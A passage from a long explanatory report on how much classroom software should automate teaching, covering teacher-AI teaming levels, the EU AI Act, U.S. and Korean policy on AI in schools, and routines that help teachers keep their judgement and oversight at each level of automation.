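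- **Praxical:** The teacher rewrites the first few comments to ask for a drawing, and the software does the same in the rest. Reading them, the teacher notices that a drawing won't help students who only made a slip in multiplication, and changes the instruction again.
- **Synergistic:** The teacher wants to give no marks because the final answer is wrong. The software replies that this would treat the student like those who wrote 4/10 and never found a common denominator. The teacher has to defend the decision or change it, and the discussion continues until the two agree.

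Cukurova's slides predict minimal growth in competence at the transactional level. At the situational level, teachers become more aware of what is happening in the class, and at the operational level they have to turn their judgement into explicit rules. At the praxical level, they can also learn by seeing what the software does with their corrections. These predictions are reasonable, but they come from the framework, not from tests of teachers' skill.

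The first four could all be level 1 on Molenaar's scale if the teacher approves every mark before students see it. The teaming levels describe how much teacher and software affect each other's thinking, not who acts. Cukurova and colleagues say that a higher level doesn't guarantee better teaching, and a teacher who wants a letter translated doesn't need to debate it with the software.

Their review covered 103 studies of AI tools for teachers, published between 2010 and 2025. About 39% of the studies involved generative AI. The reported shares, apparently for that group, are 14% transactional, 23% situational, 67% operational and 2% praxical. These add up to more than 100%, so some studies must count at more than one level. None of the tools reached the synergistic level.

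The shares describe research rather than teachers' practice. Cukurova and colleagues think that transactional use probably dominates in practice, and the two-prompt conversations in Turkey support this. Their examples of the fourth, praxical level include the marking study by Liu and others and the PromptHive study, so the evidence for that level is mainly about speed, workload and the quality of the product.

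### Whether an AI that argues back would build skill

The case for the fifth level is that software that only follows a teacher's corrections can't get much better than the teacher. If the teacher wrongly believes that a student with a wrong answer has understood nothing, praxical software will learn to mark that way. An objection from the software could expose the mistake, and answering it could make the teacher think harder about what the student knows. Kirschner, who is otherwise critical of AI in teaching, also recommends using it as a sparring partner.

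The review includes no tools at this level, so there is no direct evidence for the claim. Cukurova and colleagues also doubt that current models can disagree meaningfully, since training on human preferences may make them too agreeable. Teachers can partly get around this by asking a chatbot for the best objection to their lesson plan, but those who most need to hear an objection may not think to ask.

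Evidence from other fields gives some reason for doubt. Cukurova and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred experiments. In 58% of the studies, people working with AI performed worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Many of these people may still have done better than without AI. The combination was more likely to outperform both when the person alone was better than the AI. That is discouraging for weaker teachers, although the experiments measured joint performance, not what people learned.

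A weaker teacher could also give in to the AI. In the experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues on judging tutors' praise, written explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. An AI that argues well might have the same effect, and a teacher who agrees because the argument sounds convincing has not necessarily learned to mark better. Cukurova and colleagues add that software that can resist bad instructions could also resist good ones.

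Discussing each of the 28 tests with the software for one minute would take 28 minutes, more than the 25 that AI saved in the earlier marking example. The software would have to prompt a discussion only rarely, perhaps when the teacher's mark differed a lot from its own.

According to Cukurova's slides, neither the teacher nor the AI has unilateral authority at the synergistic level. This is a problem because a teacher who can't overrule the software can hardly answer to a parent for the mark. The software could instead raise objections and leave the final decision to the teacher. That would probably keep most of the benefit, since the teacher would still have to think about the objections.

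Researchers could test whether handing over marking weakens teaching by comparing three groups of teachers. The first would receive finished marks from an AI, the second would receive the same marks from an AI that sometimes objects when they change one, and the third would mark by hand. Some of the objections should be wrong, to see whether teachers can reject them. After a term, all three groups would mark new work without AI and predict which mistakes their students would make next.

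To find out whether relying on AI weakens a skill, researchers have to test people without it. The OECD describes a field experiment in Turkey in which students did 48% better with the standard version of GPT-4 but 17% worse once they lost access to it. If researchers had tested the students only while they had GPT-4, they would have seen only the improvement.

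## Who sets the level of automation and who answers for the result

Teachers in the Turkish trial could decide how to use their AI assistant, even if many used it badly. With other classroom software, most of the level of automation may already be settled before a teacher first logs in. A company has set the defaults, a school or district has bought the product, and sometimes a government has required it or a law has restricted it.

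### One threshold and the people who set it

Cognitive Tutor's designers, for example, set its mastery threshold at 0.95. With the settings used earlier, a student who gets everything right must do one more problem per skill than at 0.90. Over 20 skills, that adds 20 problems per student, or 560 for a class of 28. A company that changes the default therefore changes the work of every class that uses the program, and teachers may not notice.

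The school or district then decides which program to buy and who may change its settings. California requires school boards to provide for "substantial teacher involvement" in choosing teaching materials, including software, according to the California Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI in schools. This gives teachers as a group a say before the purchase, but it doesn't help a teacher who joins the school a year later and can't switch off the time limit in a program like Math Garden.

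Even when teachers can change a setting, they often don't. In the Maryland trial, only two instructors ended the term with their AI assistant set to guide students instead of giving answers.

| Who | What they decide about the threshold | What the teacher can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The default, and whether anyone can change it | Change it, if the setting exists |
| School or district | Which program to use, who controls its settings, and whether results count towards grades | Argue before the purchase, or move individual students on |
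| Government | Whether schools must use the program, and for which students | Adapt the lessons around it |
| Lawmakers | Which uses are banned or need human oversight | Rely on those rules where they apply |

Suppose the school now decides that the share of skills a student has mastered will make up 20% of the maths grade. The software and the threshold stay the same, but a mistake that used to mean a few extra problems for a student can now lower a grade. The decision also changes what EU law requires of the software's maker and the school.

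### Which classroom tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as *high-risk* and attaches duties to them. Four of these uses are in education: deciding on admission or assigning students to schools and courses, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should get, and watching for cheating during tests. The Act's wording, which Media and Learning (2026) reproduces, covers evaluations even when schools use the results to "steer the learning process". Taken literally, that wording could include almost all adaptive software, since a program that picks the next problem based on a student's last answer is steering the student's learning.

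The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the phrase much more narrowly. An evaluation counts only if it contributes to a final decision about a student's education or career, such as a final grade, which excludes ongoing feedback that helps students improve. The draft lists adaptive learning systems, intelligent tutoring systems and learning analytics as tools that should not be high-risk. Snappet's choice of problems and Lumilo's alerts would therefore not be high-risk.

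| What the software does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Proposes marks for tests that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Writes unit reports that a teacher uses when deciding end-of-term grades | Yes |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Yes |
| Monitors students for cheating during an exam | Yes |
| Adjusts the difficulty of practice, or gives hints | No |
| Shows a teacher how students are progressing | No |
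| Averages marks to help the teacher decide a final grade | No, because the task is narrow and procedural |
| Helps a student who chose to use it outside school requirements | No, unless it leads to a recognised qualification |

The mastery threshold is hard to classify under the draft. As part of a practice program, it is not high-risk. But the draft also counts software as high-risk if it assesses a student's level to determine the most suitable course or "training module" to follow next. A program that moves a student from fractions to decimals does much the same on a smaller scale, and the draft doesn't specify how large a topic must be to count as a module.

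The case is clearer if the threshold affects grades. A school that uses a practice program this way may take on the maker's duties, because the Act can treat anyone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider.

Drawing the line at grades makes sense because a badly chosen problem wastes a minute, while a wrong grade can keep a student out of a course. Small companies might also stop making practice software if every hint came with legal duties. But small decisions can affect grades too. A student who stays below the fractions threshold all spring may never reach decimals, and then lose marks on a decimals test that the teacher sets and marks by hand. The software would have helped cause the low grade without evaluating any work that counted toward it.

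Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI that infers students' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Unbound Academy's Arkansas proposal included tracking emotions by webcam, which would probably have been illegal in the EU.

### What makers and schools will have to do

For high-risk systems, the Act divides human oversight between the maker and the organisation that uses the system, which is normally the school. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the rule for makers. They have to design the system so that the person overseeing it can:

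- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires schools to assign oversight to staff with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Schools must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. They must tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

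These duties would give teachers much of what they need for real control, since a teacher who oversees AI grading would have to be able to understand a mark and reverse it. But neither article sets a minimum amount of time for this. A teacher with four classes of 28 who gets one hour to check 112 AI-marked essays has about 32 seconds for each. The teacher could legally override any mark but would not have time to read most of the essays. Courts or regulators might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but a school could also take it to mean just a training video and a help desk.

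The rule on automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on makers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. A maker might treat an on-screen warning as enough to comply, but the warning would not give the teacher more than the current 32 seconds per essay.

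These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including those in education. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) puts the delay at sixteen months. Until December 2, 2027, a school that uses AI to mark exams has no duty under Article 26 to appoint a trained overseer, although data protection law and national rules on exams still apply.

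### A human teacher by law

American states have mostly protected human jobs or parental consent rather than giving teachers control over software. California came closest to giving them that control. As first drafted, its bill AB 2148 would have let teachers refuse to use any educational technology, or refuse to make students use it, without punishment. It would also have limited schools to technology that teachers could quickly and easily turn off.

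The California Assembly Committee on Education found several problems with the bill. Its definition of educational technology included software for attendance, grades and messages to parents, and might also have covered school alarm systems. The committee asked whether teachers should be able to switch software off for a whole class or for particular students, and what would happen to students with disabilities whose education plans depend on it. The Small Schools Association objected that students would get unequal access to materials if some teachers opted out. The California Federation of Teachers replied that schools usually introduce software without asking staff, and that neither teachers nor students have a clear right to refuse it even when it doesn't work.

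The critics were right that the bill was too broad. A teacher has a professional reason to reject a program's choice of fractions problems, but that reason doesn't extend to refusing to record attendance. Legislators removed the right to refuse instead of limiting it to teaching decisions. EdSource's *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports that the governor signed the shortened bill on June 30, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the text on GovBuddy's *AB 2148*, the law defines public school employees and contractors as natural persons. California already had a similar rule for community college instructors.

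The new law therefore protects the presence of a person but does not change that person's control over teaching. A district could employ a human teacher for every class and still let software choose the tasks, set the pace and mark the work. The law does not limit AI grading. Because Alpha School's guides are people, the law might not even rule out a public version of the school, which the teachers' federation wanted to prevent. Other rules, such as those on teaching credentials, could be a bigger obstacle.

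A New Jersey bill would also require public school employees to be human, but it had not passed as of September (News 12 New Jersey, *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms*, 2026).

So far, the officials who approve charter schools have largely decided whether a publicly funded school can be taught mainly by software. Arizona approved Unbound Academy, while Pennsylvania rejected its application in January 2025, partly because the teaching model was untested.

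Other states let parents decide. In September 2026, Florida's education board approved rules requiring parents to opt in before students in public and charter schools can use AI teaching tools directly (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). New laws in California let families opt out of school laptops (Associated Press, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*). These rules respect families, but they can make a teacher's job harder. If 20 of 28 families agree to the software, the teacher has to run the lesson at two levels of automation at once or drop the software for everyone.

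States can also raise the level of automation. Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026) reports that New Mexico required students from kindergarten to second grade to learn reading skills from Amira, an AI avatar, and that parents are now objecting. A reading teacher there might still decide how to use the rest of the day, but not whether a six-year-old should practise with the program.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

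South Korea tried to set the level of automation for the whole country. In March 2025 it introduced AI digital textbooks for maths, English and computer science, starting with some primary grades and the first years of middle and high school. The textbooks assessed what each student knew, adapted the material, and reported progress to the teacher on a dashboard. The education ministry promised that teachers would be able to rearrange and add content. On Molenaar's scale this is level 2 or 3, depending on how much a teacher left to the software.

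The government had first planned to make the textbooks compulsory. Teachers' unions objected that it was moving too fast, that teachers had too little training, and that students would spend even more time on screens. Parents and opposition politicians raised similar concerns, and the government made the textbooks optional for the first year.

About a third of schools adopted the textbooks, including nearly every school in Daegu but fewer than one in ten in Sejong. Teachers' opinions of the same product are unlikely to differ that much between the two cities. The regional education offices promoted the textbooks with very different enthusiasm, which probably explains much more of the gap. An individual teacher can therefore have little choice even when a programme is voluntary.

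The dispute in the Korean parliament was about whether AI textbooks should have the legal status of official textbooks. Schools have to use official textbooks, so a program with that status can become part of every lesson. Parliament voted to remove the status in December 2024, but the acting president vetoed the bill. After a change of government, parliament passed a new law in August 2025 that made the AI textbooks supplementary material. Schools may still use them but no longer have to treat them as textbooks, and roughly half of the schools that had adopted them stopped within months.

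This shows how much the textbooks' official status and the funding behind it had supported adoption. It is weaker evidence that the textbooks were ineffective, because schools had used them for only a term or two, and many may have stopped because they could no longer count on the government to pay.

The new law gave teachers back the choice of whether to use the textbooks, at least where the school left it to them. It did not improve their control within the software. A teacher at a school that kept the textbooks has the same dashboard and settings as before.

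### England's plan for AI tutors

In England, the government wants to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged secondary students and aims to have the tools in schools by the end of 2027. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that researchers consider the evidence for AI tutors "lacking". Teachers are supposed to help develop the tools, which could give them some influence over the defaults. But only a small group of teachers will advise on the design, and the thousands who later use the tools will need choices of their own.

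The most important of these decisions may be which students get a tutor. If eligibility depends on family income, the government will already have made much of that decision. A student from a poor family who is doing well in maths could qualify, while a classmate who is two years behind might not. Teachers would also need to decide when students use the tutor and whether it follows the class's current topic. The trials described earlier suggest that students who are behind often make little use of AI tutors without an adult's help, so a plan that only provides access could fail to help the students it is meant for.

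### Where students and teachers disagree about control

Governments, companies and unions usually argue about what teachers should control, but the result also affects students. *Mind the Trust Gap*, from October 2026, compares the views of 16 students aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers in Germany. The researchers showed each person eight short picture stories about AI in class, covering what to learn, when to get help, what data to share and whom to work with. The student made the decision in half of the stories, and the software made it in the other half.

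Both groups wanted people to be able to correct the software. They also agreed that some students would choose well if they had more freedom, while others would pick easy tasks. They differed on other points:

| | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom students trust | Their teachers more than AI | Many feared that students would trust AI more |
| Learning data | Private, apart from what their own teacher needs | Teachers need access, including to weak students' data |
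| Groups | Being with people they get on with matters most | Groups must also get everyone to contribute |
| Asking for help on screen | A good option for shy students | Useful, but some found it artificial |

The disagreement about trust could do harm, because teachers who wrongly think students would rather hear from the software may step back when students want their help. One teacher thought students might see groups chosen by the computer as fairer, because teachers use groups to separate troublemakers. But students said the software would have no information about friendships or bad days.

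The disagreement about data is harder to settle because each side has a good reason. A teacher with 15 years' experience expected low-performing students to refuse to share their data, which would leave the dashboard missing data on the students who need help. Students were willing to share with their own teacher but worried about parents and classmates, and wanted to know who would see what. A school could meet both concerns by giving the class teacher access and telling students exactly how far that access extends. One teacher preferred not to tell a student about an alert, so that the student could work without pressure. Under the EU rules, schools would have to tell students about a high-risk system that helps make decisions about them, but most alerts of this kind come from tools not classified as high-risk.

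This is a small study. The researchers expected that most participants had never used such software in class, so the participants' views may change with experience. The students and teachers also came from different classes, so the study can show that the two groups see control differently, but not how often a teacher misjudges their own students.

### Responsibility without control

Suppose a student in the fractions class spends six weeks below the mastery threshold and misses the unit on decimals. A parent asks the teacher why. The company set the threshold at 0.95, and the district locked it so that all its schools would have comparable data. The dashboard shows a red bar but not the answers behind it. The teacher is the only person the parent knows to ask, but could neither see the reason for the decision nor change it.

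The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame and protect the company and the institution, even if that human had little control over what happened.

The European Commission's draft guidelines could have this effect if schools read them carelessly. When software recommends a student's level, the guidelines give "ultimate decision-making responsibility" to teachers and other responsible staff, who may accept or override the recommendation. That is fair if the staff have the information, authority and time to disagree. The Act will require at least some of this for high-risk systems from the end of 2027, but it may require none of it for the practice program that held the student back, although a parent will expect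 the same answer from the teacher in either case.

It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they could have known and changed. The company should answer for the threshold and for errors in its estimates, the district for locking the setting, and the teacher for ignoring an alert they had time to act on. But each may then blame the others, as happened when Ofqual's algorithm lowered students' A-level grades. The parent needs one person who has to reply and can get the decision changed. While the setting stays locked, that person has to be someone at the district.

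## How teachers can keep their judgement at each level

Teachers who want to keep their judgement need working habits as well as permissions. If the district unlocks the mastery threshold and lets the teacher see the answers behind the red bar, the teacher could explain the decision to the parent and change it, but might still never look at the answers. Which habits help depends on how much the software does.

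### One scale or two dimensions

On Molenaar's scale, control passes from the teacher to the software as the level rises. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland thinks this loss of control is avoidable. If it is not, good habits can only slow it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and argues that good design can make both high. He traces the single scale to a ten-level list by Sheridan and Verplank from 1978, and criticises the levels of driving automation, which Molenaar later adapted, for building in an unnecessary trade-off.

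One of his examples is a pump that gives pain medicine to a patient after surgery:

| | Low patient control | High patient control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | A drip delivers a fixed dose | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes |
| **High automation** | Software sets the dose from sensor readings | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a safe dose from sensor readings and the patient's condition |

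The last design automates more than the simple drip and also gives the patient more say. Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy*, apply the same idea to schools. They argue that teachers can keep their judgement without banning generative AI, as long as they keep control of the decisions with serious consequences. Their framework is conceptual, and they leave testing it to later research.

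Shneiderman is right that the level of automation doesn't determine how much control a person has. If Math Garden let teachers switch off its time limit, they would have more control at the same level of automation. But automation and control are harder to separate in a classroom than in his examples. The patient in his example feels the pain and makes one decision at a time. A teacher whose software makes 420 choices in a 45-minute lesson could check about 135 of them, at 20 seconds each, if they did nothing else. Better design can help the teacher pick the right ones to check, but the share they can check still falls as the software makes more decisions.

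Shneiderman also accepts that high automation with high control isn't always the goal. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and people who play the piano want to make the music themselves. He leaves open how people can stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, and how they can keep skills they might need when the automation fails.

### Setting the rules before the lesson

Molenaar has since helped to extend the scale. Topali, Ortega-Arranz and Molenaar (2026) acknowledge in *Transitioning from general-purpose to educational-oriented Generative AI*, a chapter in the OECD's 2026 outlook, that the scale mainly covers enactment, the lesson itself. A teacher who plans beforehand and revises afterwards could keep a lot of control over software that acts alone during the lesson.

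Topali and colleagues give the example of a tool that gives students feedback on their work. The teacher first sets the criteria, what the comments should focus on (such as the argument rather than the grammar), and how detailed and quick they should be. The software then comments on every student's work without the teacher's involvement. Topali and colleagues say the teacher keeps "complete control" over the plan and how the tool functions.

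In the fractions class, the teacher might tell such a tool to comment only on the method, to phrase each comment as a question, and to wait until a student has tried twice. These are teaching decisions that the teacher can give reasons for. But the bereaved student, who missed the lessons on common denominators, can't answer a question about the method and may give up before a second try. If the teacher's rules suit 95% of the work, one or two of the 28 students will get an unsuitable comment, and the teacher won't know which students they are.

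The teacher also misses what they would have learned from reading the work, both about the class and about how well the rules are working. If the questions confuse half the class, a teacher who sees no examples has no reason to change them. The teacher in this example controls the policy but not the individual case, so "complete control" is too strong. A teacher who sets rules in advance can exercise professional judgement about individual students only if some cases come back for review.

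### What teachers asked for when they helped with the design

Topali and colleagues also worked with Dutch secondary teachers on a chatbot system for schools. They interviewed 10 teachers and 12 students, discussed the teachers' needs with a group of nine teachers, and then had eight teachers try a mock-up with invented student data.

The teachers wanted to give the chatbot their own course documents and to limit how it answers. One suggested use of these limits was to make the chatbot wrong more often, so that students would have to check its answers. Teachers also wanted to see how students used it. If a student relied on it too much, some teachers would have the software respond automatically, others preferred an alert, and others might not mind.

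Seven of the eight teachers expected the system to help them understand students' progress, and five expected it to give them more autonomy or control. Four discussed whether this would be worth the added complexity and work. These are expectations about a mock-up, so they can't show that teachers would use the controls in a busy week, or use them well.

Topali and colleagues conclude that design and automation should be considered separately. A tool that automates little can still restrict teachers if its makers fixed everything in advance. Teachers can have a lot of control over a highly automated tool if they helped to design it, but this applies mainly to the teachers who took part, not to those who use the tool later.

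### Control before, during or after

Rules set in advance also depend on the software following them. In *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026), Li, Wang and Wang compared three points at which teachers could take control. They asked 24 primary maths teachers to make pictures for word problems, such as one about three trays with two cupcakes each. Every teacher used three tools for about 12 minutes each, in varying order:

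- With control before generation, the teacher described the picture in a chat and an AI model drew it. To correct it, the teacher could mark an area and describe the change, and the model then drew the picture again.
- With control during generation, the software first proposed a layout of labelled boxes. The teacher could move, add or delete boxes before the model drew the final picture.
- With control after generation, the software produced a draft made of separate objects, and the teacher could move, copy or delete each cupcake directly.

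The researchers then counted the objects in the pictures. The ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Teacher's control | Pictures with the right number of objects | "The tool behaved in ways I expected" | "The image matched the number of objects" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11 of 90 (12%) | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| During | 70 of 117 (60%) | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| After | 91 of 93 (98%) | 6.0 | 6.8 |

Teachers preferred having control after the picture was generated for accuracy and predictability. Thirteen said a small edit changed only what they meant it to, whereas some found that the other tools also altered parts they wanted to keep. But the differences on the other eight questions, including ease of use, mental effort and willingness to use the tool again, were not statistically reliable. Fifteen teachers wanted a mixture, in which they describe a picture, get a draft, and then edit its objects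 by hand.

The timing of control can't explain the whole gap between 12% and 98%, because the third tool built its drafts from a structured description of the problem, while the other two used an image model that was bad at counting. A newer image model might do much better. The study is stronger evidence that teachers can correct a tool's output when they can see the mistake and fix it without disturbing the rest. But it is easier for a teacher to count six cupcakes than to check a program's estimate that a student understands common denominators.

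The result also shows a limit to setting rules in advance. Teachers in the first condition stated clearly what they wanted but usually got the wrong number of objects. A teacher who gives a feedback tool its criteria should therefore test it on a few invented answers before students use it.

### What happens to information about a student

Software also draws conclusions about students, which are harder for a teacher to correct than a picture. In *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 educators in one Midwestern US city how they would set up AI that helps students explore careers. The group included teachers, a counsellor, school leaders and homeschooling parents. They watched a video of possible features and discussed their own designs, and 12 completed a diagram of what the AI, students and adults would do.

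The researchers identified five kinds of decision in these designs. They apply equally well to the fractions class:

| Decision | One educator's answer | The same decision in the fractions class |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may draw on | The district's own materials first | Which methods may the hints use? |
| When activity becomes a conclusion about a student | Show a timeline of when the AI inferred an interest | How many wrong answers mean that a student lacks the skill? |
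| Whether the conclusion lasts | Students carry their own record to the next session | Does an estimate from a bad week still count next month? |
| Who sees it | Administrators see the class as a whole, not individuals | Can parents or the head teacher see the estimate? |
| What follows from it | Alert the teacher, who decides whether to redirect the student | Does the student get easier work, or does the teacher get a message? |

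The bereaved student shows why these decisions should be separate. The estimate of 0.12 was correct, and it could reasonably prompt a conversation. It would be much less reasonable to carry the same number over into the next school year or use it to decide which maths group the student joins.

Educators disagreed about several settings. One wanted the software to remember students' interests, while another rejected any stored memory because of school data rules. One wanted adults to enter "as little as possible", so that their assumptions would not narrow a student's options. Another warned that students who click through a dull activity produce "junk data". A single default would suit some of these educators badly.

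Choosing settings was also difficult. One educator could name the bottlenecks in her work but didn't know enough about AI to say how it might help. The video and examples made the choices easier to discuss, which suggests that teachers need more than a settings page. Chen and colleagues studied imagined designs, so their findings don't show whether these controls would improve decisions in a real class.

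### Which measures researchers have tested

These studies and the earlier evidence suggest several ways to protect a teacher's judgement. Some are based on trials with teachers or tutors, and others are inferred from related evidence.

| Measure | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the software's product directly | Pictures in the study by Li and colleagues were nearly all correct, though that tool used a different generator | Tested with teachers in one session |
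| Show the student's work behind an alert | Lumilo's teachers used recent errors to question its diagnosis, and their students learned more | Tested with teachers, together with other features |
| Give a written reason for a recommendation | Tutors accepted more of the AI's verdicts, right and wrong, and were not significantly more accurate | Tested with tutors, with no clear benefit |
| Let teachers adjust thresholds | Teachers asked for settings like these, but Maryland instructors rarely changed theirs | Wanted by teachers; benefit inferred |
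| Form a view before seeing the AI's | Tutors made fewer mistakes on the cases that the AI got wrong if they had not seen its verdict | Inferred |
| Sample decisions that nobody saw | Simple statistics, and the limits on a teacher's time | Inferred |
| Teach regularly without the tool | Research on automation, and students who did worse after losing access to GPT-4 | Inferred |
| Have the right to switch the tool off | Cases such as Math Garden, where teachers could see a problem but not fix it | Inferred |

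The routines below apply these measures to each level. None of the studies described here tested them as complete packages, and the suggested numbers are starting points.

### Level 1: software informs or drafts

At level 1 the teacher makes every decision, but the software may influence how the teacher sees the problem. The decision most at risk is therefore what a student or lesson needs. A dashboard label can supply an explanation before the teacher has thought of one, and a chatbot can produce a worksheet before the teacher has decided what it should reveal.

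The simplest way for teachers to protect their judgement is to write down their own view before seeing the system's output. Before opening the dashboard, the teacher could note which students will probably struggle with 1/2 + 1/3 and why. Before asking for a worksheet, the teacher could write the goal and two mistakes that the problems should bring out. The teacher can then compare the dashboard or draft with these notes. If the teacher expected six students to add the top and bottom numbers and the dashboard shows 11, the teacher learns something useful about the earlier lesson.

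In the earlier marking example, the teacher could mark five of the 28 tests before seeing the AI's marks for them. This would reduce the time saved from about 25 minutes to 20. The teacher should look again at any test where the two marks differ, but matching marks could still both be wrong, since the tutors and the AI in the experiment on praise tended to fail on the same cases.

While using the tool, the teacher should be able to click on a label to see the student's answers. They should also be able to dismiss the label and change one part of a draft without regenerating the rest. The student's answers are more useful than a fluent explanation because the teacher can draw a different conclusion from them than the label does. Afterwards, the teacher can check which mistakes the worksheet brought out and which students the dashboard missed.

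A teacher's judgement has become nominal when the only reason they can give for including an example in a worksheet, or for thinking a student needs help, is that the tool suggested it. Accepting many drafts isn't a bad sign in itself, since many drafts may be good.

New teachers are most at risk because they are still learning to make these choices. The OECD recommends that education develop people's skills without generative AI, then with educational tools, and then with general-purpose ones. A school could follow the same order with trainees by having them plan one topic by hand before they ask a chatbot to plan the next. This suggestion is an inference from advice about learning in general, and it would take time when trainees have little to spare.

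### Level 2: software takes over single tasks

With a program like Snappet, teachers are most at risk of losing their say in what kind of practice each student gets. They can't review every problem, so they have to control the program's choices mainly by setting limits.

Before the lesson, the teacher should decide the topic, how hard the problems may be, and when the class will stop to discuss one problem together. Difficulty suits an adjustable threshold because the teacher can think of it as the number of problems a student will probably get wrong. The teacher might choose five or six out of 15 for most of the class, and four for a group of three students who have lost confidence. With a setting labelled "challenge: medium", the teacher would not know how many wrong answers to expect.

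During the lesson, the teacher needs to see the current difficulty and each student's last few problems. The teacher should be able to change the difficulty for one student, keep that change until a chosen date, or give everyone the same problem. Each of these should take one or two clicks. Shneiderman recommends rapid, incremental and reversible actions, with immediate feedback to show that each has taken effect.

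Afterwards, the teacher can check a random sample of the software's choices. If 5% of all its choices are poor, a teacher who checks ten has about a 40% chance of finding at least one poor one (1 − 0.95^10), while a teacher who checks 60 has about a 95% chance. Checking ten a week for six weeks would therefore probably reveal a fault this common, but could easily miss a rarer one.

Poor choices are also likely to cluster, because a student whom the software has assessed wrongly may get a series of unsuitable problems. The teacher would do better to pick two students after each lesson and look through everything they did. With 28 students, this would cover the class in 14 lessons, or just under three weeks of daily maths. Students who never cause trouble should be included, since the teacher is otherwise least likely to look at their work.

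A teacher's control is nominal at this level if they can't say what a particular student practised that week or don't know what the difficulty setting is. Leaving a default unchanged can be a good decision, but only if the teacher knows about the default.

The right to switch the tool off also starts to matter at level 2, because the software now acts on students directly. The teacher should be able to switch it off for one lesson or one student without asking permission or losing the rest of the software. This right should cover only teaching decisions, and it is of little use if the teacher has nothing to use instead. For example, a teacher can't realistically switch off a fractions program during a lesson if the school has no other fractions problems.

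### Level 3: software runs much of the lesson

At level 3, the decision teachers are most at risk of losing is when a student moves on. It is easy to overlook because when the software moves a student on too early, as Cognitive Tutor often did, the difficulty might only show up in a later topic.

The teacher should set the mastery threshold by topic. Much of the later work depends on finding a common denominator, so that skill might need a threshold of 0.95, while 0.90 could be enough for a skill that the class will practise again next month. The teacher should also decide when the software can move students forward on its own. A good rule would be that it can advance students who reach the threshold, but must alert the teacher before moving a student past a skill they haven't mastered.

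Teachers can also set thresholds for feedback and alerts. In the OECD outlook, Cukurova gives the example of software that monitors group work. The teacher sets how many minutes a student may go without contributing before the software encourages them to take part. A teacher who knows that one student likes to listen first could allow that student more time. This example illustrates how the setting would work, but it isn't evidence that teachers would choose good thresholds.

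During the lesson, each alert should come with the answers that caused it. The timeline that one of Chen's educators proposed would also help, because it could show that the estimate for a student fell on Monday after two wrong answers and that the software has chosen easier problems since then. The teacher could undo that decision and mark the Monday answers as unreliable. Without that mark, the software would make the same decision again at its next update.

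The review afterwards should cover both kinds of error. For overrides, the teacher could record a brief reason, such as "understands it already" or "class starts decimals on Monday", and check two weeks later how the student is coping. To find stuck students the software missed, the teacher should talk to students it did not flag. With the middle alert setting from the earlier example, the software misses about four stuck students over five lessons. A teacher who visits two unflagged students per lesson would often miss them on the day, but a rota would eventually reach a student whom the software repeatedly fails to flag.

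If a teacher goes to students only when an alert arrives, the software has taken over the decision about whom to notice. Another warning sign is that the teacher overrides the software only because of the timetable, never because of something they learned about a student.

Regular lessons without the tool are most valuable at this level, because teachers who mainly respond to alerts get little practice in judging for themselves. A teacher could hold one every two weeks. Before the lesson, the teacher writes down which of the 28 students can solve 3/4 + 1/6, and then the students try it on paper. Comparing the results with the teacher's predictions and the software's estimates shows how accurate each was.

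Suppose the teacher predicts 21 students correctly in October and 15 in January. Tossing a coin would get 14 right on average. One bad result could be due to chance or a harder problem, but several in a row would suggest that the teacher no longer knows the class well enough to supervise the software. If the software's estimates are wrong instead, students may have learned to succeed only in the program. The lesson also shows whether the teacher still has the materials and confidence to switch the software off.

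### Level 4: software teaches a subject

At level 4, no teacher routinely monitors the lessons, so measures that depend on watching them no longer work. The decision most at risk is whether this way of learning still suits a particular student. Software can keep adjusting the next task without ever suggesting that the student would be better off in a class, studying another subject for a while, or working with a person who explains things.

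Someone has to decide beforehand what the student should achieve, how many hours it should take, and when a teacher must step back in. The school could require contact with a teacher after three days without progress, after a sudden change in working habits, or whenever the student asks. It should also decide which conclusions about the student the software may store and who may see them, because no teacher is in the room to correct mistaken ones.

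During the course, the student and family need a named teacher who can pause the program, change its goals or arrange something else. The teacher needs a record short enough to read before a conversation. The teacher can change next week's work, but can't recover a month the student has already spent on unsuitable work.

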